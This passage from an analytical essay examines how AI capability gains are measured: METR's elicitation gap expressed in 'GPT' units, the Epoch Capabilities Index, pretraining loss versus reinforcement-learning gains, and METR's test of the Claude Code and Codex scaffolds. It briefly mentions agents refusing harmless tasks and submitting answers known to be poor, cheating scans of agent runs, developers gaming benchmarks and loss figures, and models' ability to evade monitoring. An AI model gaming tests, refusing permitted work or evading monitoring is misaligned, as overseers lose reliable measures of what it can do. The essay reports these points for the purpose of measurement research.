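The log-odds share also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose METR had added 195 tasks so easy that every agent completed them. The three success rates would become 52.5%, 65% and 69%. Both gains in points would halve, so the share measured in points would stay the same. The log-odds share would rise from 0.17 to 0.35, even though no agent had changed. If the extra tasks were so hard that every agent failed them, the log-odds share would fall to 0.15.

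Points still aren't the right scale, because they depend on which difficult tasks are in the set. METR notes that raw success rates would be evenly spaced if the tasks were evenly spaced in difficulty. Its protocol tries to achieve this spacing by grouping tasks into levels, each covering work that takes people four times as long as the level below, and adding up the average success rate at each level. Adding easy tasks then shouldn't change an agent's expected score. The experiment used plain success rates, so adding easy tasks could change its share of 0.31.

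### What one "GPT" contained

METR described the size of an elicitation gap in "units of 'GPTs'", where one GPT is the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. It measured this step with its most elaborate scaffold on both models and called the improvement comparable to the gain from post-training. If the two gains were exactly equal, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored about 12% with that scaffold, about 26 points below GPT-4's 38%.

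On that assumption, post-training was worth 1.0 GPTs and METR's own work 0.31. Measured in log-odds, they were worth 1.4 and 0.24. The headline result that post-training was worth about one model generation therefore holds only when gains are measured in points.

METR measured the post-training gain with the basic scaffold and the generation step with the full one, so the fraction mixes two set-ups. In the full scaffold, the reward model was a fine-tuned copy of whichever model was writing the actions, so switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 improved the reward model as well as the model writing the actions.

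Unequal effort is another problem, since METR had tuned its agents mostly for GPT-4. If equal work had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 12% to 18%, one GPT would have been 20 points, and post-training would have been worth 1.3 GPTs. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw version of GPT-4. If more work had raised its score from 5% to 15%, the post-training gain would have fallen to 15 points, or about 0.6 GPTs at the original step size.

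In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) suggests testing this by asking whether another team would be likely to improve the result significantly. Spending the same number of hours on each model would not settle the question, since one may need far more help than the other. The guidelines separate real limitations from "spurious" failures, which a small amount of training or a better scaffold can remove. Examples include refusing a harmless task, ignoring the required format and handing in an answer unchecked with most of the budget left. Such failures can change a score a great deal but are weak evidence of underlying ability.

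Many of the raw model's failures were probably of this kind, because it had never learned to follow instructions. Some of the 26 points may therefore reflect abilities that GPT-4 already had but could not use as an agent, which makes "one GPT" a poor description of how much OpenAI's post-training taught the model. The gain still matters a lot to safety testers, because someone who tested only the raw model, with a basic scaffold and a quick prompt, would have seen 5% and badly underestimated GPT-4.

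The most basic difficulty is that the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 already includes GPT-4's post-training. Let b be the score of raw GPT-4, g that of GPT-3.5 Turbo and q that of the finished GPT-4, all with the same scaffold. The worth of post-training in generations is

(q − b) / (q − g)

This equals 1 whenever b equals g, whatever the value of q. If raw GPT-4 and finished GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the same, post-training that lifted GPT-4 to 30% and post-training that lifted it to 90% would both be worth one GPT, because the unit grows along with the enhancement. METR's figures for post-training don't fit this formula exactly because of the two scaffolds, but they have the same weakness. It doesn't apply in the same way to METR's own improvements, because they started from OpenAI's finished model.

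### Reasons for higher or lower figures

METR gave several other reasons to distrust its numbers. It had chosen tasks whose difficulty it expected to be informative for these agents. For some task families, it first ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent and kept the family only if the agent succeeded at least once. This filter removes tasks on which all the agents would have scored zero, so it may exaggerate the differences between agents. It distorts a comparison in GPTs less than one in points, because it probably inflates both the gain and the step between model generations.

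Other limitations could make the estimates too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 less on these, which would leave more room for easy improvements. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed training the model to imitate examples and probably adjusted only a small part of it. Someone with the full weights might do much better. METR also did not try some obvious techniques, such as using human demonstrations to fine-tune the model that writes the actions.

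Weak prompting of the raw model would mainly inflate the 26-point gain from OpenAI's post-training, while restricted fine-tuning and untried techniques would mainly reduce METR's 8-point gain. Both would make METR's work look smaller next to OpenAI's than it should, so the share of 0.31 is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of what outsiders could add. That share is also only as reliable as the 8-point gain, which may be zero.

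### Model generations in 2026

In March 2024, "one GPT" had a fairly clear meaning because GPT-4 had been the strongest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Epoch AI found that no later model has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks.

People still use pairs of models as a yardstick. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 index points, "similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5". The same 8 points look very different with other pairs from the same set of scores:

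| Pair of models | Time between releases | Step in index points | 8 points in this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 | 29 months | 24.0 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 months | 8.2 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 14 weeks | −0.3 | −28 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 4 weeks | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 12 weeks | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 7 weeks | 2.1 | 3.8 |

So an enhancement worth 8 points could be a third of a generation or nearly four generations. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 cannot serve as a unit because the newer model scored slightly lower. The smallest steps are also too uncertain to divide by. Epoch AI's intervals are 153.4 to 164.0 for GPT-5.4 and 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5, so they mostly overlap. By July, updated scores had widened that step from 2.1 points to 2.4, which alone would lower the last figure in the table from 3.8 to 3.3.

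The size of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. The March 2023 version scores 126.0 on the index, and the June 2023 version, which METR used for its main comparison, scores 121.8. The step to GPT-5 is therefore 24.0 points from the March version and 28.2 points from the June version.

The gap between two models also doesn't convert neatly into time. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, but Edwards and Emberson estimate that open models lag by four months on average. A reader who used their comparison with OpenAI's releases to measure the lag would get about twice that estimate.

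A generation no longer implies a particular increase in training compute either. Each whole-number GPT traditionally used around 100 times as much as the last, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The gains in 50% time horizon were much more alike, with Epoch AI reporting a 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

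This shift makes the problem with METR's denominator worse. In 2024, one could at least think of a generation as mostly a bigger pretrained model, with post-training added to it. When a new release uses the same base model as the last one, or a closely related one, most of the improvement between them may come from post-training. Dividing a post-training gain by that improvement compares one round of post-training with another. The result can help someone decide whether to wait for the next release, but it doesn't measure how much pretraining would have produced the same gain.

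Some recent comparisons use the idea more loosely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call the 2.1 to 2.2 points that a search tool added on a coding benchmark "comparable to a routine model upgrade", without naming one. Elsewhere they say papers treat gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances. By that standard, the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from a change of scaffold would be worth 2.4 to 4.8 upgrades. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, use "model upgrade" for the difference between Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, which come from different companies.

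The step from a small model to a larger one can also stand in for a generation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), many scaffolded versions of GPT-5.4-mini outscored GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on tests of reasoning about what other people think. Those scaffolds were worth more than the step from the small model to the large one, measured with no scaffold on either. METR instead measured the step between models with its best scaffold on both. The two methods can disagree because a scaffold may help one model more than the other. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that a difference between scaffolds on one model does not carry over to another. A buyer choosing between a scaffold and a larger model would therefore also need the larger model's score with the scaffold.

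## Reinforcement learning on similar base models, measured on a capability index

In reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used RL to build reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. A unit based on model generations, like METR's "GPT", doesn't separate the gains from RL from those of pretraining, because a new generation usually uses more of both.

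Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offers a cleaner comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He set the index scores of several models beside their pretraining loss, which measures how well each one predicted text before any RL. Three OpenAI models had almost the same loss but were up to 22 index points apart. A fourth had a clearly better loss but scored in between.

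### Fitting the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, gave each model a single ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They estimated these for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

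P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. In log-odds this is just logit P = a(C − D).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models with abilities of 130, 140 and 150 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. With a slope of 0.2, the same models should score 12%, 50% and 88%. The time-horizon curve has the same shape, but the difficulty of a task comes from how long people take to do it. The index has no such outside measure and estimates difficulty from the models' scores.

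Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on A and 27% on B. Its ability must be 10 points above A's difficulty and 10 points below B's, so B is 20 points harder. If two other models each score 50%, one tested only on A and the other only on B, the one tested on B is 20 points more capable. The real fit adjusts every ability, difficulty and slope together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Epoch AI explained when it launched the index that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them.

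Benchmark scores alone do not determine the index's zero or unit. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two index scores are fixed, they are listed without confidence intervals. One point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

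Ho and colleagues used a different unit and found that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap is about 13 points on the public index, so one of their units equals about 21 points.

The formula also assumes that a model with no relevant ability scores 0%, which is wrong for tests where guessing can earn points. In an analysis of a single benchmark, WeirdML V2, Epoch AI first rescaled each score to (score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate) and set negative results to zero. On a four-option test with a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 100%, a raw score of 40% would become 20%.

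### Seven models by loss and by index

Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over text that the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity".

Kaplan was replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the losses of OpenAI's models two weeks earlier. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase.

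oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists Kaplan's figures for seven models. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and the last column of the table adds Epoch AI's public scores as a check, with confidence intervals. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
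|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |

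Each company measures loss with its own code, so a Claude loss can't be compared with a GPT loss. Among OpenAI's models, the move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which added 10 points on Anthropic's index, can serve as one pretraining step. The move from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points with hardly any change in loss, so it was worth 2.2 pretraining steps. By the same calculation, o1 was worth 1.55 steps. The two updates to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a total of 10 points, or one step.

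Epoch AI's scores produce similar estimates of 2.1 steps for o3, 1.6 for o1 and 1.3 for the Claude updates. These estimates depend heavily on the size of the pretraining step, which is uncertain. If GPT-4.5's true score were at the top of its interval and the other scores were exact, o3 would be worth 1.7 steps. If it were at the bottom, o3 would be worth 6.1. It is more certain that o3 gained more than GPT-4.5 did, since their intervals don't overlap. The first Claude update is too small to distinguish from zero on Epoch AI's scale.

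OpenAI also gave GPT-4.5 some post-training, so it doesn't show the effect of pretraining alone. The 22 points are what RL and related changes added to a base model about as good as GPT-4o's. The same training might have added more or less to GPT-4.5, so the 2.2 steps are not a fixed conversion rate between the two kinds of training.

Some of the gain comes from using more computation on each question. Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3 use their "high" reasoning setting, and its score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows 64,000 tokens of thinking. RL trained these models to make good use of a long chain of thought, but the buyer pays for those tokens on every question, and the index doesn't include that cost. Giving a reasoning model even more computation seems to add much less. Epoch AI puts o3-pro, which works longer on each answer, 2.0 points above o3, and GPT-5 Pro only 0.3 points above GPT-5.

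Gains outside the two companies can be smaller. The thinking version of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 145.1 and the ordinary version scores 140.4. The difference of 4.7 is about half a pretraining step in Epoch AI's points.

The longer history of the index is roughly consistent with a large effect from RL. Epoch AI found that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and connects this with reasoning models and more use of RL. However, OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration occurred only at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether the same change happened there later. If so, the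 10 points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained at constant loss were part of Anthropic's older, slower trend. Timing alone doesn't establish what caused either acceleration.

### Why the loss barely moved

GPT-4.5 is far ahead of o3 on loss. The pretraining step to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028, while the move from GPT-4o to o3 lowered it by 0.002, or 0.07 steps. If a 0.028 drop in loss is worth 10 index points, o3 should have beaten GPT-4o by 0.7 points. The actual gain was 22 points, so the lower loss accounts for about 3% of it.

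Pretraining loss misses what a model learns during RL, mainly because developers measure it on the raw model, before RL begins. Measuring it again after RL would probably not help much, because RL rewards a model for reaching a correct answer, and a model can get better at checking its work without getting better at predicting the next token in someone else's code. Letting the model think first doesn't help either. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

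Pretraining loss can't measure the value of an enhancement, because enhancements by definition come after pretraining. It is useful here as a control, because when two models have the same loss, a better base model is less likely to explain the difference in their scores.

OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so that control might have missed a change in pretraining that helped mainly with biology or mathematics. Equal loss also doesn't prove that two products share a base model, and it can't separate RL from other changes after pretraining, such as fine-tuning on written examples. The 22 points are best read as the combined effect of all the changes after pretraining, with RL as the most likely main cause.

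### Loss as a shared measure of progress

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes loss for a different purpose, as a possible common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. (The two tasks are equivalent, because a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits.) On this view, tracking progress on that process is the key to understanding where AI is going.

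Kaplan describes the proposal as "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Pachocki's best evidence is the losses. overfeed.news reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and colleagues calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI achieves a drop in loss equal to that from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 in about nine weeks. Loss reflects a large part of what changed in 2026, whatever its failings as a measure for 2024.

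Loss has practical advantages too. Using it doesn't require choosing a list of benchmarks, and models can't reach a maximum score. A limit on loss would also account for companies learning to train better models with the same compute, which a limit on compute would miss. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan nevertheless has three objections to using loss as a limit, which oaoage summarises. Loss doesn't capture gains from RL. A company can change its measured loss by rearranging training or reformatting the test. A cap on loss would also push development towards RL, which could be more dangerous.

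The table of seven models shows how the first and third objections fit together. Suppose OpenAI had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89. GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit and o3 would not, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. A company that wanted the most capable model within the rules would have put its effort into RL. Pachocki's "other measurements" might close this gap, but then those measurements would be limiting capability, rather than the loss.

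Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing loss figures but shares the first objection, saying that loss misses "at least half the picture". OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. That progress was worth about 26 points by Epoch AI's scores.

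Mowshowitz also explains how the loss per token can change without any change in ability. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer makes tokens 25% longer, the same quality of prediction gives a loss about 25% higher, unless someone corrects for it. The change came with GPT-4o, so it would not by itself explain why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have such similar losses. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so it is hard to know where to set a limit.

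Kaplan would rather track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The measure of overall capability would presumably include something like the index, which does capture gains from RL. But developers can game the index too, by training a model on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

### How far published tests lag behind the frontier

The index can also measure how out of date research on AI is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 records and used a classifier to pick out 18,574 that evaluated a model. For each paper with enough information, they subtracted the tested model's index score from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

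The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers in the September 2026 version. An earlier version found a gap of 10.85 points in a sample of 4,766 papers, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) quotes that figure. Both gaps are slightly larger than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

Much of the uncertainty comes from test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the other dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because researchers who report their dates also tend to use newer models, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would make the tested models look older than they were. There is good evidence that a gap exists,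 but its size is much less certain than a figure with two decimal places suggests.

The 10.45-point index gap reflects only which model the researchers chose, not how well they elicited its capabilities, although the paper calls its subject the "publication elicitation gap". The paper divides the problem into three parts. Temporal lag means testing an old model, and tier lag means testing a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available. The third part is missing information about settings such as reasoning, tools, scaffold and prompt. The index gap covers the first two parts, and the paper tracks the settings separately. A researcher who tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no tools would presumably still get credit for GPT-5's full 150 points, which Epoch AI fitted to results at the high setting.

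Tier lag varies a lot between model families. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4o mini scores 1.3 points lower than GPT-4o, while Claude 3 Sonnet scores 6.9 points lower than Claude 3 Opus.

The evidence shows that papers report settings poorly, but it doesn't show that performance was lost. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts state whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor also multiply rough fractions for settings such as reasoning, tools and scaffold, and get a model working at about 12% of frontier capability. They present this as an illustration and warn that four of the fractions include the effect of a change of model. The scaffold fraction of 0.53, for example, also reflects a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

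Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR for the claim that elicitation matters much more than model version. If they mean METR's experiment with GPT-4, the figures don't support this, because METR's best scaffold added only about a third as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. To find out how much elicitation matters in the published literature, someone would have to rerun a sample of the studies with the same models and better settings, which they leave to others.

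### What can distort an index score

An index score depends on which benchmarks go into it. Kaplan mentions science problems and code among the things that RL teaches, and both are common benchmark subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers. The 22 points may therefore overstate how much o3 improved at work that is harder to grade. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally, and that few benchmarks capture the complexity of real work.

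New data can also change old comparisons. GPT-5.2 is 1.8 points above GPT-5.1 in the Epoch AI scores used here, which include models up to December 2025, but 4.0 points above it in the scores from spring 2026.

For a narrow enhancement, the averaging matters more. For example, a model might score 50% on each of ten benchmarks with equal slopes of 0.1. If a search tool raises one score to 73% and doesn't change the others, the gain is worth 10 index points on that benchmark, but the model's ability over all ten rises by only about 0.9. Adding 2.3 percentage points to every benchmark would raise it by the same amount. A buyer who needs a model for web research should care a great deal about the difference between these two enhancements, which the index doesn't show.

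A developer could just as easily overstate the search tool's benefit. Because the method can score a model from any subset of benchmarks, the developer could test the tool only on the benchmark where it helps and report a gain of 10 points. Anyone comparing two versions of a model should therefore use scores from the same benchmarks.

Anthropic's index is different from Epoch AI's. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the institute, explains that Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal. Few results connect the two sets, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even so, both indexes rank the seven models in Kaplan's comparison in the same order, and their scores differ by at most 2.2 points, for o3. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but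 it isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic's scores for OpenAI's models probably rely heavily on the same public results.

Scaffolds and settings also vary within the data. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. At a slope of 0.1, that difference would equal about 12 index points if this were the only benchmark. If it were one of ten similar benchmarks, the difference would move the overall score by a little over 1 point, a large part of the 3-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet. The problem is worse if one company's models consistently get better scaffolds than another's, because adding benchmarks would not average out the advantage. Ho and colleagues list comparable testing conditions among the improvements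 they want.

The index is better suited to RL than to scaffolds. RL produces a new model, which Epoch AI and others then routinely test on many benchmarks. To value a scaffold this way, a tester would have to treat the model with the scaffold as a separate model and run both versions on the full range of benchmarks, including question-and-answer tests where a scaffold is of almost no use.

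## Claude Code and Codex, measured by time horizon

Claude Code and Codex are the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI offer with their own models, and both companies have put a lot of work into them. In February 2026 METR tested whether models can finish longer tasks with them than with plain research scaffolds, and found no clear gain. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. GPT-5 probably did a little worse in Codex than in Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds.

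### The scaffolds and the checks

Triframe calls the model several times before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals, after which Triframe carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is closer to ReAct, since it takes one action after another, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also works in a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both commercial scaffolds have much more elaborate prompts than METR's, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

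Anthropic and OpenAI tuned their scaffolds to their own models, while METR's are general, which should have favoured Claude Code and Codex. But METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better with Triframe. Each commercial scaffold was therefore compared with the stronger of METR's two for its model, and its multiplier would have been higher against the weaker one.

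METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It already had results for the two models in its own scaffolds, so it only had to run them in Claude Code and Codex. For these runs it added messages showing the agent how many tokens remained, and it retried requests that timed out.

To check for faults in the set-up, METR read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the default scaffold. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. This check could only help the commercial scaffolds, because it looked for tasks where they had done worse. A language model also scanned all the runs for cheating, and METR manually reviewed the ones it flagged.

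Some of the failures came from the way the agents worked. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a report to a user who didn't exist, offering to do more. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, it repeatedly used up most of them with a script that didn't print the answers.

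METR also wondered whether Claude Code needed more tokens. It plotted the score each agent would have had at smaller budgets, counting any unfinished run as a failure. Most curves levelled off, but Claude Code's was still rising somewhat at 8 million tokens. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

### From win rates to a multiplier

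METR reported that Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and that Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Each sample is a random redraw of the results. METR explained in a March 2026 note on its methods that it draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the time-horizon curve again.

A win rate of 50.7% puts the median multiplier for Claude Code almost exactly at 1. The median for Codex is below 1, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 29% of the time.

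The win rates alone don't determine the size of the multiplier, because it also depends on how widely the samples spread. Suppose the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve and the 95% interval extends by a factor of 2 each way. The estimate for Codex would then be 0.69, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.4. With a factor of 1.5, the estimate would be 0.80, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.2. Claude Code's estimate would be about 1.0 in both cases, but the wider interval would run from half to double ReAct's horizon.

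A factor of 2 is a realistic guess for the error in a time horizon. METR called this the usual error for a single model in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, and said that comparisons between models are a bit more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Two scaffolds running the same model should overlap even more in the tasks they succeed and fail on. But the errors are larger for strong models. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

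The test is therefore good evidence against a very large gain from either scaffold, such as fivefold, but weak evidence against a 30% gain. METR's conclusion that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models fits the data. METR also saw no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR gave several reasons why the commercial scaffolds might do better than this. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might make better use of Codex, though METR doubted that it would more than double the horizon. METR had also adapted the two scaffolds only roughly, and a prompt that discouraged agents from giving up early might have helped moderately.

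The larger limitation is that METR's agents had to work alone, while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the work in progress. A report that ends by offering further help is useless in an automated test but sensible in a conversation, and a user could have told Opus 4.5 to abandon its poor solution. The multiplier therefore doesn't measure how much the scaffolds help someone who is supervising them. Even for unsupervised work, the result may not carry over to other tasks. For example, Claude Code greatly improved Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research.

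The time horizon also leaves out running costs. Triframe calls the model many times before each action, so it may well cost more per action than Codex. If it does, Codex could be the better choice for a buyer even if its multiplier is somewhat below 1.

### Too few long tasks

METR's suite had 228 tasks in 79 families at the time, ranging from about a second to 30 hours of human work. Only tasks near an agent's horizon help much in locating it, since an agent nearly always solves the short ones. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the useful tasks take humans hours, and the suite had few of them.

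Suppose a scaffold multiplies the horizon by 1.5. With a slope of 0.6, which is typical of METR's fits, the success rate on tasks as long as the old horizon would rise from 50% to about 59%. If each task gave one all-or-nothing result and the two scaffolds' results were independent, METR would need about 250 tasks of that length before the difference was statistically significant. Detecting a doubling of the horizon would still take nearly 90 tasks. Testing both scaffolds on the same tasks lowers these numbers, but probably not enough to detect a small gain.

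Running each task more often doesn't solve the problem, because eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

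With so few tasks, their subjects also affect the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. A scaffold that helped only with such contests could have raised the model's horizon noticeably without making it better at ordinary programming.

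When a suite has no tasks long enough for the model to fail reliably, the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data, and the resulting estimate can be badly wrong. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well one of OpenAI's models does without writing out its reasoning. The first fit gave a horizon of 150 minutes, but adding ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes.

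METR's suite had a similar limit. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, so any enhancement that raised it by more than a third would have put it above that limit.

In November 2026 METR released an update with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and harder to measure. Repeating the scaffold comparison on the new tasks should give a more precise multiplier for strong models. However, it is expensive to have several people spend days or weeks on each task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer,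 and estimates are less reliable than measured times.

### Sensitivity to the fitted curve

The shape of the curve can change a horizon as much as a good enhancement would. In its March note, METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The table lists some of the results, all for the same model and scaffold, with only the analysis or the choice of data changed.

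| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Ratio to the standard result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | 1.00 |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | 0.75 |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 0.70 |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 0.64 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.60 |

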